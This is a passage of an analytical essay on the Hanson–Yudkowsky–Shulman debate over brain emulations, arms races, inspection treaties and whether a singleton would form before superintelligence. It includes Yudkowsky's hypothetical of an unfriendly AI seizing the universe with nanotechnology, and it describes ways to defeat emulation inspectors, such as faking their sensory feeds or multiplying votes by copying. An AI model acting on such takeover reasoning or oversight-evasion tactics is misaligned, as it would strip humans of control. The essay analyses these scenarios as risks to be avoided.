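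Hanson expected peace mostly because of how people already behave. War is rare, and he thought it was becoming rarer. Most conflicts take place within systems of peace and property, where winners seldom hurt others much by spending their gains. Firms that expect other firms to seek profits let themselves depend on suppliers and customers, so they have something to lose from a fight. He added that governments have wasted a lot of money trying to win technological races, because they choose the wrong races and overestimate the advantage of being first. This last point shows that racing is often foolish, but it is hardly reassuring, since a government that overestimates the advantage of being first is more likely to race.

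### Why Shulman expected governments to take over

In his comments on Hanson's first emulation post, Shulman thought it was easy to predict how governments would see emulation. If a private firm sold emulations, they would soon outnumber humans, push wages below what a human needs to live, and upset the world's military balance. Democracies would have to deny them the vote or hand them power. He thought governments would be more likely to let private citizens own nuclear missiles than to allow such sales without control. Even if the government left the firm alone, its chief executive might hesitate, because profits are worth little if the product soon destroys the economy in which they could be spent.

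Tomasik (2013) makes a similar prediction about AI in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*. He cites the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, as evidence that the American government can make technical breakthroughs when it tries. He allows for exceptions if AI improves too suddenly for anyone to react, if its developers stay hidden, or if they move to a country that protects them. An emulation project would be harder to hide than a small AI team because it needs machines that can scan a whole brain. A sudden breakthrough in emulation is more plausible than a hidden project, particularly if cell models are the last technology to arrive.

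Nationalisation would weaken Hanson's argument, because his peaceful world depends on firms that want revenue, and a ministry of defence can do without it. Nationalisation would also replace dozens of competing projects with a handful of governments. It would not create a singleton by itself, since several governments could each take over their own country's projects.

### When trade no longer protects the weak

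Hanson had written that self-interest would discourage the rich and powerful from capricious destruction, as it always has. Shulman replied that the usual self-interested reason for sparing another group is the chance to trade with it or tax it. That reason disappears if the group's labour is worth less than the cost of keeping its members alive, and its land and materials are worth more in another use. Altruistic reasons would remain. He expected most leading powers to plan at first only to disarm other people, killing only as necessary to stop them from developing similar capabilities. But he thought a state able to disarm all the others safely would tend to do so.

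Hanson called these comments "crazy paranoid rants" and asked whether any social scientist found them plausible. Miller, an economist, said he did. He thought war is rare today mostly because it isn't profitable, and that people fight readily when it is. He cited the Yanomamö of Brazil, saying that more than a third of their men die in warfare. Hanson agreed that war can be profitable, but asked for good reasons to think it would be in the scenario he had described.

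Shulman's reason applies best to countries without emulations. Suppose France and Japan both have them and a third country has none. The third country's workers can offer the other two almost nothing that an emulation couldn't supply more cheaply, but its land and minerals are still worth taking. France and Japan don't need each other's labour either, since each can copy its own engineers, but they may still need each other's discoveries. Tomasik discusses a similar argument that nanotechnology would give countries less reason to refrain from attack, because they could make all their own goods and energy. He suspects that they would still be desperate to trade knowledge, for fear of falling behind. If he is right, countries with emulations have a reason not to attack each other, but it doesn't protect countries without them, so the result could be multipolar and still very bad for most countries.

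### The American and Chinese militaries

In "Billion Dollar Bots", Miller suggested that the American and Chinese militaries might fall into a prisoner's dilemma. Each would take huge chances with safety to improve its odds of winning, whatever the other did, even though both would prefer that everyone slow down and make sure emulations were safe. Miller hoped that the United States would be so far ahead that China wouldn't try to win and America could go slowly, but China's growth rate made him doubt it. His hope conflicts with the first premise of the argument from a long gap, which requires a close race. A close race makes it harder for the leader to dominate, but it also gives both sides more reason to be reckless.

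Whether the two militaries are in a prisoner's dilemma depends on how bad it is to lose. Suppose winning is worth 1 to a country, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and losing to a rival who avoids disaster is worth L. If both countries are careful, they are equally likely to win, so each expects (1 + L)/2. A country that rushes while its rival is careful wins unless it causes a disaster, which has probability d, so it expects 1 − d. A country therefore gains by rushing against a careful rival only if d is less than (1 − L)/2.

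If losing is as bad as a disaster, L is 0 and a country will accept a risk of up to 50%. If the loser keeps 80% of what the winner gets, it will accept only 10%. When the risk is below the threshold, Miller is right and both countries rush. When it is above the threshold, two careful countries have no reason to change, but a country that expects its rival to rush will rush too, because the rival creates the risk of disaster anyway and it would rather win than lose. The outcome then depends on what each country expects the other to do, as Hanson said. So either he or Miller could be right about the same technology, depending on whether defeat means a smaller share of the new wealth or permanent subjection.

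*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a formal model of such a race among several teams, each of which can skimp on safety to finish first. According to its abstract, reproduced on the reference page *AI arms race*, additional teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Enmity has much the same effect as a low L in the example above. Surprisingly, more information also increases the danger in the model, so openness might not make a race safer unless it came with some power to stop the teams.

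### Smooth, steep and broken ground

Yudkowsky objected to "total tech war" as much too combative. He preferred "winner-take-all", and argued that whether a technology is winner-take-all depends mainly on the technology itself. He described three possible landscapes in a comment on Hanson's post.

In a smooth landscape, nobody can take over even if competitors share nothing. In a steep one, a competitor who works alone can pull ahead through compound growth and dominate the rest, but if everyone shares, even the leader produces only a small part of the progress it uses and can't dominate. In a landscape with cliffs, sharing doesn't prevent a takeover. Even if the competitors trade every result up to some date, whoever makes the next discovery can still take over the world. One of them may also leave the agreement, keep reading what the others publish, and build up private advantages until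 it can take over.

He concluded that self-fulfilling prophecies are possible only in the steep landscape. If competitors there expect a fight, they stop sharing, and one of them then gains the dominance they all feared. On smooth ground, fear can't produce a winner, and where there are cliffs, a winner can emerge even if competitors trust each other. He is right about dominance, but fear can still cause a war on smooth ground, where two countries can ruin each other over an advantage neither could have obtained.

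Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology probably belonged in the steep landscape and AI in the one with cliffs. He did not assign emulation to any of them. He separated AI from nanotechnology partly because AI projects differ so much in design that they have little to exchange. Emulation projects would have more in common, since they all copy human brains, and a shortcut that made one person's emulation cheaper would often work for others. He also thought that insight mattered more in AI and would open larger gaps between projects. For emulation, the size of the gaps depends on which technology comes last. If computing comes last, the first emulations are slow and expensive and the landscape is fairly smooth. If the last cell model comes when computers are already cheap, its discovery could be a cliff.

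After the first emulation, how much a country gains from secrecy depends largely on how many rivals continue to share. Suppose 25 countries have equal hardware, pool all their research, and make exponential progress (p is 1 in the earlier model of emulated researchers). One of them stops publishing but still reads what the other 24 publish. It now knows everything they know plus its own secrets, but its own work is such a small part of the total that its lead levels off at about 4% (24/23 of their knowledge). With two rivals who still share, it would end up with twice their knowledge. With a single rival who naively went on publishing, its advantage would grow without limit, reaching about eightfold by the time the rival had doubled its knowledge ten times.

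Yudkowsky worried more about a partner who secretly held back a trick for running emulations ten times faster. If the country that stops publishing can run ten times as many researchers on the same hardware, it ends up with 1.7 times the knowledge and about 17 times the research staff of each of the 24 others. That is an alarming advantage, but the others together still do more research. With a thirtyfold trick, it would do more than all of them combined and leave them further and further behind. In this example, pulling away like that takes a trick worth a factor of at least 24, the number of rivals who share. Among three equal powers, a factor of two would be enough.

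These figures assume that nobody duplicates anyone else's work, that countries can use published results at once, and that the secret never leaks. Still, they show why nationalisation matters, since the same discovery might be harmless among 25 independent competitors but decisive among three governments. If savings come mostly in small pieces, as Hanson expected, emulation probably belongs in the steep landscape, where trust between competitors matters most.

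Miller suggested that Hanson and Yudkowsky were describing different periods. Hanson claimed that no group would dominate after emulations appeared, while Yudkowsky was talking about the period starting roughly a day before the intelligence explosion. Miller wrote that the two claims would not conflict if there were a long gap between the two events. However, governments that expect an intelligence explosion at the end of the gap have a reason to hoard discoveries and hardware during it, and they may stop sharing while sharing could still keep them evenly matched.

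### Ten points or a thousand

Yudkowsky supported his view of AI with a hypothetical case. An "unfriendly" AI, whose aims take no account of human beings, acquires nanotechnology before anyone else. It expects 10 utilons (units measuring how fully it achieves its aims) if it shares and trades, and 1,000 if it takes over the universe. Yudkowsky asked whether Hanson agreed that it would take over. Hanson answered that it certainly would if "unfriendly" meant that the AI saw itself as fighting a total war, but that Yudkowsky had not defined the word.

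The next day Yudkowsky replied that a winner-take-all technology only gives somebody the option of becoming a singleton, and that some agents would use it kindly. Hanson said that he would fight if he knew he was in a total war, and that he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if he accepted Yudkowsky's assumptions. But he warned that new AIs might be unable to take over the world easily. If so, a project that announced a plan to do it could start a serious conflict needlessly.

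The payoffs leave out the possibility of failure. If a failed attempt is worth nothing, the AI should try whenever its chance of success is above 1%. A government that controlled the first emulations would probably value the options differently, because people who already have nearly everything they want gain little from owning the rest of the universe. If trade is worth 10 to that government and conquest 12, it should attack only when its chance of success is above 83%.

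Shulman doubted that people's wants are so limited. He imagined a secure ruling elite, such as the top ten thousand party members in North Korea, who could either share all future resources with the rest of humanity or keep them. He said he would not be surprised if they kept them, since doing so would increase their expected future well-being a millionfold. Miller made a similar point about ten people on an island with a limited stock of food, each of whom could live longer if the others were dead. These arguments are strongest for rulers who expect to live as long as their energy supply lasts, as emulated rulers might.

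### A first strike that costs 90% of the attackers

Nuclear deterrence could keep the peace even among governments with such ambitions. Shulman conceded in 2008 that a foreign attack on the leading emulation state would still lead to nuclear war. In his 2010 paper on superorganisms, he described a case in which deterrence fails.

Suppose two powers have weapons of mass destruction, and whichever strikes first destroys the other completely but loses 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. In one power, each inhabitant cares most about her own survival, and attacking would give her a 90% chance of dying. The other power consists of superorganisms, which delete and replace copies every day and could replace the lost 90% as soon as they built new hardware from the spoils of war. Shulman concluded that they would regard the losses as no worse than ordinary turnover.

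The case depends on how fast the attacker can rebuild its hardware. Growing back to full size from a tenth of it takes 3.3 doublings, or a little over three months if the economy doubled monthly and 50 years at today's rate. The fast recovery assumes that enough chip plants and power stations survive, but a retaliating enemy would surely aim at them. The spoils are also uncertain, because a first strike that completely destroyed the enemy would leave land and minerals but few working computers.

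This kind of first strike is also much less attractive when there are several strong powers, rather than the two in Shulman's world, unless the attacker can destroy all its rivals at once. A third power of equal size that stayed out of the war would be ten times as large as the attacker the next day, and would stay that far ahead if both then grew at the same rate. Even if a superorganism did not mourn its dead copies, it would not want to be at the mercy of a rival.

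Shulman leaves open what happens to the saved copies. A superorganism needs at least one undamaged copy of each template, and could hide archives in many places before it attacked. But self-concerned emulations could hide backups too. Since the computing power an emulation needs is roughly proportional to her speed, the surviving tenth of the hardware could run the whole population at a tenth of its former speed, if it had enough memory to hold them all. Citizens who regarded restoration as survival would lose a day's memories and spend some months thinking slowly. They would then fear retaliation little more than a superorganism does. They would fear it much more only if they had no safe backups, or believed that a restored copy would be somebody else.

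Leaders who order an attack may not share their emulated soldiers' indifference to death. Biological leaders, or leaders who answer to biological voters, would still have the usual reasons to fear retaliation. Superorganisms would therefore weaken deterrence most in a state that emulations govern as well as defend.

### Treaties and who would inspect them

Shulman wrote in 2008 that an unstable race for a winner-take-all technology could end only through coordination, "such as treaties backed by inspection", or through trust in the leading developer's motives. He preferred coordination. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), he considered the objection that competition between countries would defeat any attempt to slow such technologies, as it had supposedly defeated efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The paper covers emulations and AI that programmers design from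 scratch, and discusses how both differ from nuclear weapons.

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) conclude that states have more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons. They argue that a state with slightly older weapons can usually still deter a leader, because a nuclear missile works against an enemy with better drones. But an intelligence explosion could put a rival many generations of technology behind within months, and the leader might then be able to disarm it safely. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so delays of several years are normal even with espionage.

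Such a treaty would also be harder to enforce than one on nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large specialised plants, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and machines throughout every member's territory. Other states can still impose sanctions on a country that has secretly built a bomb, but one that has secretly completed an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore them.

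Emulation would be easier to police at first, because inspectors could look for brain scanners much as they look for uranium plants. Once a brain has been scanned, the scan is a computer file, and inspectors could monitor only the computers. The best time for a treaty might be the period Miller described, when an emulation has shown that the technology works but is still too slow and extremely expensive for any country to gain much from it.

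The history of arms control is only moderately encouraging. Tomasik quotes the political scientist Ted Greenwood, who wrote in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped the United States from developing a technology it wanted and was able to pursue. Tomasik also mentions successful bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers, though countries gave up far less by accepting those bans than they would by forgoing an economy that doubles every month. He sees only a small risk that talking about arms races might start one, a worry much like Hanson's. He argues that governments that think about the problem decades in advance are more likely to cooperate and less likely to panic.

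More recent proposals concern superintelligence itself. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) calls for an international body to monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict research, though he acknowledges that verification would be difficult. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) outlines an example of such an agreement. A ban of this kind would lengthen the gap between the first emulations and a singularity if it were in force when the emulations appeared and emulated researchers on every side obeyed it.

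In his 2010 paper, Shulman suggested that emulations could solve the inspection problem themselves. Suppose two governments distrust each other, and each is staffed by copies of a different person. They form inspection teams that include copies from both sides, and run each team inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering. The members can jointly inspect the sensory feeds entering the program, and each can raise the alarm independently. Messages to the outside must be public and too short to hide codes. After each inspection, the governments revert the inspectors to an earlier saved state so they can't carry military secrets home.

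A country could admit such inspectors to its most sensitive laboratories with much less fear of spying. Shulman expected that if many superorganisms joined the arrangement, it would grow into a singleton. It would become one when the inspectors could overrule even the strongest member, and that member could then no longer restart the race.

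## Whether a balance would last through a long gap

The fifth premise of the argument from a long gap is that no singleton forms, by treaty or by conquest, before superintelligence appears. A singleton could form without a war, through inspection and agreement. Suppose several groups have working emulations and none is close to victory. More time lets the weaker groups copy the leader, which makes the balance more even, but it also gives anyone who wants to unite the world longer to do it.

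### How far the followers would catch up

A simple model shows when time helps the followers. It is only an illustration, and nobody in the debate proposed it. It describes one leader and one follower with three quantities:

- g is the follower's capability as a share of the leader's, so that 1 means they are equal.
- λ is the leakage rate, at which the follower closes the distance by imitation, trade, hiring or theft.
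- Δ is the leader's advantage in growth rate, meaning how much faster it would grow than the follower if nothing leaked.

The follower's share g changes at the rate dg/dt = λ(1 − g) − Δg. The term λ(1 − g) is what the follower gains by copying, which shrinks as less remains to copy. The term Δg is what it loses because the leader grows faster. Growth they share drops out because it leaves the ratio unchanged.

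If Δ is 0 and λ is 1 a year, the distance between the follower and the leader shrinks by 63% every year. A follower that starts near zero reaches 39% of the leader's capability after six months and 99% after five years. The hopeful view of a long gap assumes this kind of catching up. If Δ is above zero, the follower levels off at λ/(λ + Δ) of the leader's capability, however long the gap lasts. The table uses a λ of 1 and a follower that starts near zero.

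| Leader's growth advantage (Δ, per year) | After six months | After one year | After five years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 63% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 37% | 57% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 32% | 43% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 18% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

When Δ is 1, the follower has 49% after two years, and another century would add less than one percentage point. If the two had started equal, the follower would fall to 57% in the first year and keep falling towards 50%, so a long gap would undo the initial balance.

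Fast growth makes a large Δ more likely. An economy that doubles every month has a continuous growth rate of about 8.3 a year, so a leader that grows only 10% faster than its rival has a Δ of 0.83, and the rival levels off at 55%. With the same 10% advantage in an economy that doubles every 15 years, the rival would stay above 99%. Faster leakage would narrow the gap, and a λ of 12 a year would raise the 55% to 94%. Some leakage would probably speed up, because emulated engineers could take a rival's product apart in minutes, but chip shipments and human spies would not move any faster.

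λ and Δ may both change over time. If governments stopped sharing as superintelligence approached, and λ fell to zero while Δ stayed at 0.25, the follower's share would halve every 2.8 years. If p is above 1 in the earlier model of emulated researchers, being ahead makes the leader grow even faster, so Δ rises and the limit keeps dropping.

The model also leaves out military force. Half the leader's capability may be enough for a country whose missiles would survive an attack, while 99% may be too little if whoever strikes first wins. The model also ignores mergers. If a leader has four followers, each with half its capability, the leader and any two of them together hold two thirds of the world's capability. Finally, the model ignores differences in hardware. A follower can obtain leaked designs but not the leader's chip plants, so if its emulations are 99% as efficient as the leader's but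 it has a tenth of the computers, it can run only about a tenth as many emulations.

### Why time might favour unity

A world of several powers can turn into a singleton, but the reverse is much harder, because a singleton can by definition prevent any threat to its supremacy. Even a small yearly chance of unification therefore adds up. If the chance is 2% a year, the balance has a 90% chance of surviving five years but only a 36% chance of surviving fifty. If the leader has no growth advantage, the sixth year of the gap adds less than half a percentage point to the follower's share but carries the same risk of unification as the first. Once the followers have caught up, a longer gap mostly makes unification more likely.

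The 2% is invented, and the true figure could be much lower. The world has never had a single ruler, which is fairly good evidence that uniting it is hard. But Bostrom argues that the long-run trend is towards coordination on larger scales, and that it would logically end in a singleton. He warns against judging a singleton's prospects by current affairs. Better surveillance or lie detection could make one easier to form, and a series of disasters might persuade people that a divided world was too dangerous. The trend is uneven, however. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up.

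Who negotiates also matters. For officials running at a thousand times human speed, a gap of two calendar years would last 2,000 subjective years. If the 2% applied to each of those years, the balance would have practically no chance of surviving. How far the 2% would apply to subjective years depends on how much of government had been taken over by emulations.

### Competition as a reason to unite

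Powers strong enough to stay independent need a reason to give up their independence. In his 2010 paper, Shulman suggests they might do so to escape Malthusian competition. Thomas Malthus, an English economist, argued around 1800 that higher incomes lead workers to have more surviving children, whose labour drives wages back down to subsistence. Bostrom thinks rich countries have avoided this because people want fewer children than they could support, and because children take a long time to raise. Neither protection would apply to emulations, because they could copy themselves in moments and at least some would make as many copies as they could afford.

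Suppose the average emulation earns a thousand times what it costs to run. If the population doubles every day and the economy every month, average income falls to subsistence in a little over ten days. Bostrom writes that a government that guaranteed everyone a minimum income without limiting copying would quickly go bankrupt. Settling other planets and stars would not solve the problem, because an unchecked population grows exponentially, while the available resources would grow only as a power of time even if settlement spread at the speed of light.

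Bostrom worries more about what competition would select for than about poverty, which might be tolerable on its own. In one of his scenarios, uploads buy more and more of their mental functions from specialists. An upload stops doing arithmetic because a company does it better, then hires a language module, and finally pays a certified executive module to run its life. Uploads that keep all their faculties lose out to those that don't. The result could be a rich and complicated society in which nobody is conscious. In his other scenario, the workers remain conscious but do only repetitive work at the highest possible intensity. Bostrom claims only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that these scenarios won't happen.

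Play and music have survived so far partly because they signal health, intelligence or wealth. Bostrom doubts that this would continue to preserve them. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads don't need to reproduce. An upload could also have an auditor inspect its mind and certify its abilities, which would take less effort than writing poetry.

A population that kept spending on pleasure could lose its property to competitors, or it could keep everything and still shrink as a share of the whole. Suppose half of all emulations reinvest everything and double their numbers every month, while the other half spend enough on music, games and friends to grow 10% more slowly. After two years the slower half has grown about three-million-fold but makes up only 16% of the population. If growth could last ten years, it would make up 0.02%. The longer the gap, the more share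 the slower half loses, so its motive for stopping the loss should grow too.

A country could try to stop this selection alone by taxing outsourced minds and subsidising human-like ones. Bostrom argues that this would fail because selection would begin again between countries. If France imposed the tax and Japan did not, Japan's economy would grow faster until France repealed the tax or became insignificant. France might even foresee this and repeal the tax before falling behind. He concludes that only a singleton could control the evolution of its population, because it has no outside competitors to punish it for inefficiency.

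This conclusion depends on economic growth giving countries power over others. If defence took far fewer resources than attack, France could keep its tax and its way of life even with a tiny share of the world's wealth. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, since the fast growers would take all the unowned resources and put them to worthless uses. But a government that cares mainly about its own citizens might not give up its independence to save unclaimed planets. Malthusian competition gives such a government a strong reason to join a union only if it expects the fast growers to invade.

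### Burning the cosmic commons

The unclaimed resources matter much more if we look beyond the solar system. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out what a long race to colonise the stars would do to the colonists, in order to predict what signs of alien civilisations astronomers should expect. His model has no single authority. Each colony belongs to whoever arrives first, because nobody can enforce property rights against ships travelling near the speed of light. Colonies want different things and decide for themselves when to send out more ships.

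The process then selects for haste. A colony that stays to enjoy its star launches its ships late, and the descendants of faster colonies claim the next stars. After enough generations, everyone at the frontier descends from colonists who cared above all about staying there. In the model, each frontier colony grows enormously and uses its resources to build ships, but so many fail on the way that on average only one survives to found a new colony. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire, which burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

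Shulman cites this result as one of the dangers that a singleton could prevent, and adds that emulations would have to form one before they scattered into space. Hanson (2008) made the same point more generally in a later essay, "The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier", writing that our descendants' behaviour depends on how strongly they coordinate "during a crucial era", which might well be the gap between the first emulations and a singularity.

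The nearest star is more than four light years away, so no ship launched during a two-year gap would arrive before the gap ended. The powers would have to unite out of foresight. But they would probably have time, because Hanson also found two broad cases in which colonists with these frontier values should not launch ships until growth at home slows. While an economy doubles every month, resources invested at home soon produce a much larger fleet.

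A race might also do less harm than the wildfire comparison implies. Colonists who wanted to fill the universe with happy lives could travel as fast as everyone else and create those lives only once the frontier had moved beyond their reach. Carrying instructions for that later stage would barely slow a ship. Hanson gets his result by assuming that settlers who fall behind keep their ancestors' frontier values and hurry to catch up. If careful copying kept the goals carried on the ships from changing, patient colonists could hold a large part of the universe without a government over them.

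### From joint inspection to one authority

Shulman's mixed inspection teams, described earlier as a way for two governments to check a treaty, could also serve a union of many powers. Each team would contain a copy from every lineage in the coalition. Shulman imagines the teams observing and testing every citizen in the world for violations. The coalition could use their findings against a country only to punish a breach. Such teams could enforce limits on weapons, copying, and risky experiments with emulation software, so they could stop Malthusian competition directly.

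The number of inspectors needed depends on how many clans take part. If ten clans each have a seat on every team, and one team watches every thousand residents, the inspectors add 1% to the population. If a thousand clans each have a seat, there are as many inspectors as residents. The clans could instead fill each team of ten by lot. Suppose a third of the clans secretly agree to hide a violation. Any honest inspector can raise the alarm alone, so the plot succeeds at a given site only if plotters get all ten seats, which happens about once in 59,000 draws. If nine tenths of the clans are in the plot, it succeeds 35% of the time.

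To punish its strongest member, the coalition would need a joint force larger than any member's own, and the members would have to disarm far enough for that force to prevail. Mixed teams of reverted copies could also staff this force. The strongest member could leave the coalition only before the members disarmed. Alliances among human governments rarely take these steps, partly because no government can bind its successors.

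Bostrom thinks more advanced minds might overcome this difficulty by committing permanently to an alliance and proving their commitment with mind scans and technologies that control motivation. He describes how such commitments could end a general war over resources. Rival coalitions would bargain for undecided members, and people who still valued art and leisure might get good terms from the eventual winner. Those terms would hold forever, since the winners could never change sides. He calls this route costly and risky, and would prefer the parties to create the singleton without fighting first.

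### How a union could fail or be captured

An inspector's alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it. If nine of ten powers want to break the rules, the inspector from the tenth can alert the whole world and nobody will stop them. If only the strongest power breaks the rules, the others must decide whether to risk a war over an experiment that may be harmless. They may also suspect that the inspector raised a false alarm on her government's orders.

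Shulman's precautions have their own weaknesses. The open-source program protects inspectors from tampering, but they see the world only through sensory feeds, which a host country that owned the cameras and cables could try to fake. Reverting inspectors to saved states stops them from taking secrets home, but it also stops them from remembering what a laboratory looked like last month. A country could change its equipment a little each day, so that no single visit revealed anything unusual. The short public messages might preserve some of this history, but keeping them too short to hide a code leaves no room for detailed notes.

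A union also needs some way to make decisions. Yudkowsky proposed one on 30 November 2008 in "Singletons Rule OK", his answer to Hanson's *Total Tech Wars*, as a fallback in case no mind could improve itself quickly enough to take over. Uploads would set up a "centralized Constitutional operating system" to keep their descendants from burning the cosmic commons. A majority vote would control its root account, which could change anything on the system. He also mentioned a version that required an 80% majority.

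Voters who can copy themselves can easily multiply their votes. A clan with 1% of the population that doubled every day, while the rest of the population stayed constant, would have a majority within seven days and 80% within nine. Raising the threshold from a bare majority to 80% would therefore delay the clan by about two days. The founders would have to limit copying before the first vote, or give votes to the people originally scanned rather than to each of their copies. Either rule would favour some clans over others, and whoever could change it later could take control of the union without using force.

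### Which outcome would be worse

Whether the powers try to unite depends partly on which outcome they fear more, and the participants in the 2008 debate disagreed about this at least as much as about the technology. Yudkowsky found a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent". He argued that independent powers able to attack one another would waste energy on defence and deterrence, and that the race for unclaimed resources would turn most of them into frantic colonisers. He also argued that any world that has abolished slavery must have some way to stop people from doing certain things with their computers. Otherwise, a sadist could run vast numbers of captive minds in a private star system and fight off any rescuers.

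The argument about captive minds is probably his best. An emulation is a file, so anyone who steals one can imprison or torture a person out of sight. Independent countries could each ban this at home, but their police could not enforce the ban in a country that permitted it. Preventing it everywhere requires either a singleton or an agreement that no country can leave, which is nearly the same thing.

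Hanson granted that people might want a singleton if they could choose what kind, but he was wary of the war that might be needed to create one. In "Stuck In Throat", posted the same day, he agreed that if nobody could prevent rival attempts to build an AI able to take over the world, the only reasonable strategy was to try to be first with one whose aims were known and carefully chosen. But he could not believe that such an AI would improve fast enough to leave everyone else no time to react. This objection has less force against a slow union of emulations, which would not depend on such rapid improvement.

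Hanson's post "Two Visions Of Heritage", published on 9 December, revealed a deeper disagreement. Hanson described history as a steady accumulation of innovations in bodies, minds and economies, and expected beliefs and values to keep changing as innovation continued. He contrasted this with what he took to be Yudkowsky's vision, in which a small team of geniuses builds "a God to rule us all" that keeps the values they gave it for ever. Yudkowsky denied that this was his view. Two days later he wrote that programmers should not impress their own values on an AI, which should instead work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Hanson answered that many people would still regard an attempt to impose such a system on them as an act of war.

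Yudkowsky asked Hanson which changes in values he would refuse to accept, and what good he expected from a future in which almost nobody valued that good for itself. If the answer was nothing, Yudkowsky wrote, people should take almost any risk to prevent that future. Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is rather than as he wished it to be. His example of a change that did not seem terrible to him was emulations who were only mildly upset at death because many recent copies of them lived on. The example is fair, but it doesn't address the harder case of Bostrom's unconscious specialists. They would also result from gradual changes in a competitive economy, and Hanson did not say whether he would accept them.

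Hanson thought the future might not be so bad for the people it left behind. He expected later generations to ignore property claims that gave most income to a few ancients, but probably to enforce limited rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, to keep the peace among themselves. A tiny fraction of such vast wealth would be plenty for someone who no longer produced anything. Yudkowsky asked how a poor majority of AIs would replace a legal system that favoured the ancients, and Hanson said he would consider writing another post about it. The question also matters for emulations, because if they could throw out large claims together, they could presumably throw out small ones too.

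Shulman thought emulations would make a singleton easier to form, which lowers the risk that competition destroys everything people value but raises the risk that a singleton with objectionable values rules for good. The reverted copies who could protect a liberal constitution could equally sustain "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism", which he classed as an existential risk, meaning one that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Bostrom attached a similar warning to his own case for a singleton and left open what anyone should do about it now.

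It seems better to keep the powers separate for a while, since a divided world can still unite later and a tyranny with incorruptible police may never end. But waiting is also risky, as Shulman pointed out. While the powers remain separate, they will be tempted to alter minds in any way that raises output, even at some risk of madness or changed values, because a power that refuses may fall behind. The emulations who eventually form a union might then want things no present-day person would recognise as good. Shulman therefore recommended selecting and testing the earliest emulations with great care, so that any later union started from decent people.

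### Who gains by waiting

Two powers that both wanted a union could still spend years arguing about its terms. Suppose they would divide the votes in proportion to their strength. In the leakage model with no growth advantage, the leader would get 72% of the votes if it signed after six months but barely more than half if it signed after five years, so it would want to sign early, while the follower would do better by waiting. If the two start out equal and the leader has a growth advantage of 1 a year, the follower would want to sign early, because its share of the votes will fall from half to a third.

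In both cases one side expects better terms later. So a balance could last for years even if every power would prefer some union to none, especially if the waiting side believed it was safe in the meantime. That side would feel much less safe once a rival seemed close to superintelligence.

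## What the arrival of superintelligence would do to a balance

The sixth premise of the argument from a long gap is that superintelligence would not undo the balance when it arrived. How well the powers could prepare would depend partly on how much warning they got, and emulations might build a superintelligence within months even if they found the work extremely hard.

### A million copies for a month

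Hanson, who spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, wrote in "Emulations Go Foom" that his experience of AI led him to expect very hard problems. In a reply that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Shulman imagined that Hanson could study the relevant work for a hundred years in eight hours, then split into a million copies running at a thousand times human speed. Shulman asked whether Hanson's experience led him to think these copies could not build a superhuman AI within a month. He then asked the same about a million, a billion and a trillion copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. He added that the copies could experiment on working emulations to learn how human minds work.

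During that month each copy would live through 83 years, and together they would do 83 million years of research. By the end of the month, they could have solved a problem much harder than any people have ever solved.

Hanson set the question aside in 2008, along with all other machine intelligence, but he later answered a more extreme version of it in *Researcher returns diminish*. In that version, a million emulations, each a hundred times as good as an average researcher and a million times as fast, finish three centuries of AI research in a tenth of a second. Hanson replied that a million emulations at a million times human speed would cost at least as much as a trillion at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for them. He added that the same spending would speed up most other fields too, so AI would not gain much on the rest of the economy.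 Copies of a star researcher would not all be stars, since published output varies much more than anyone could have predicted from ability. He also repeated his estimate that useful progress grows only as the square root of the number of researchers.

These discounts help Hanson less against Shulman's smaller workforce. A million copies running at a thousand times human speed do the work of a billion people, which is a million times the roughly one thousand past AI researchers assumed in the objection Hanson was answering. Under Hanson's square-root rule, they would make progress a thousand times faster, completing 83 years of progress at the old pace in a month. Hanson expected AI to need about 150 more years at that pace when emulations arrived, so the copies would miss Shulman's deadline but finish in a little under two months. If the rule applies only to the number of copies and their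 speed counts in full, they would make about 2,600 years of progress in the first month.

Hanson's point about cost is stronger. A billion people is more than a quarter of today's world workforce, and no project could run that many emulations at first. But suppose that all emulations together start by doing the work of a billion people, and that their number doubles every month. After seven months, a project the size of Shulman's would need less than 1% of them. With two more months for research, the gap would be about nine months, even assuming Hanson's pessimism about research and no sudden insight.

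### Cheaper minds and better minds

Yudkowsky claimed that anyone able to make emulations vastly cheaper could also upgrade them, which points to an even shorter gap. Using a bird as an analogy, he wrote that claiming engineers could make a software copy of one thousands of times more efficient without understanding how it works is much stronger than claiming they could make the copy. If he was right, superintelligence would follow soon after emulations became cheap, and there might be little emulation economy for several powers to share.

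Hanson answered that the first emulation would contain far more detail than it needed. For example, engineers might replace a model of thousands of ion channels, the pores that let charge into a neuron, with a short formula that gave the same output. They could check the formula by comparing signals, without knowing what the neuron contributed to thought. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed in this way, but they would learn little about how to build a smarter mind.

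But these savings end once every neuron is as simple as it can be. To save more, engineers would have to replace whole circuits with programs that did the same job, so they would need to know what each circuit did. Anyone who understood the brain's memory circuits well enough to rewrite them could probably enlarge them too. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore much stronger for the later savings, which Hanson expected to be hard to find and come mostly from many small improvements. The summary of *The Age of Em* on Hanson's site assumes that nobody can usefully reorganise an emulated mind beyond a limited set of tweaks.

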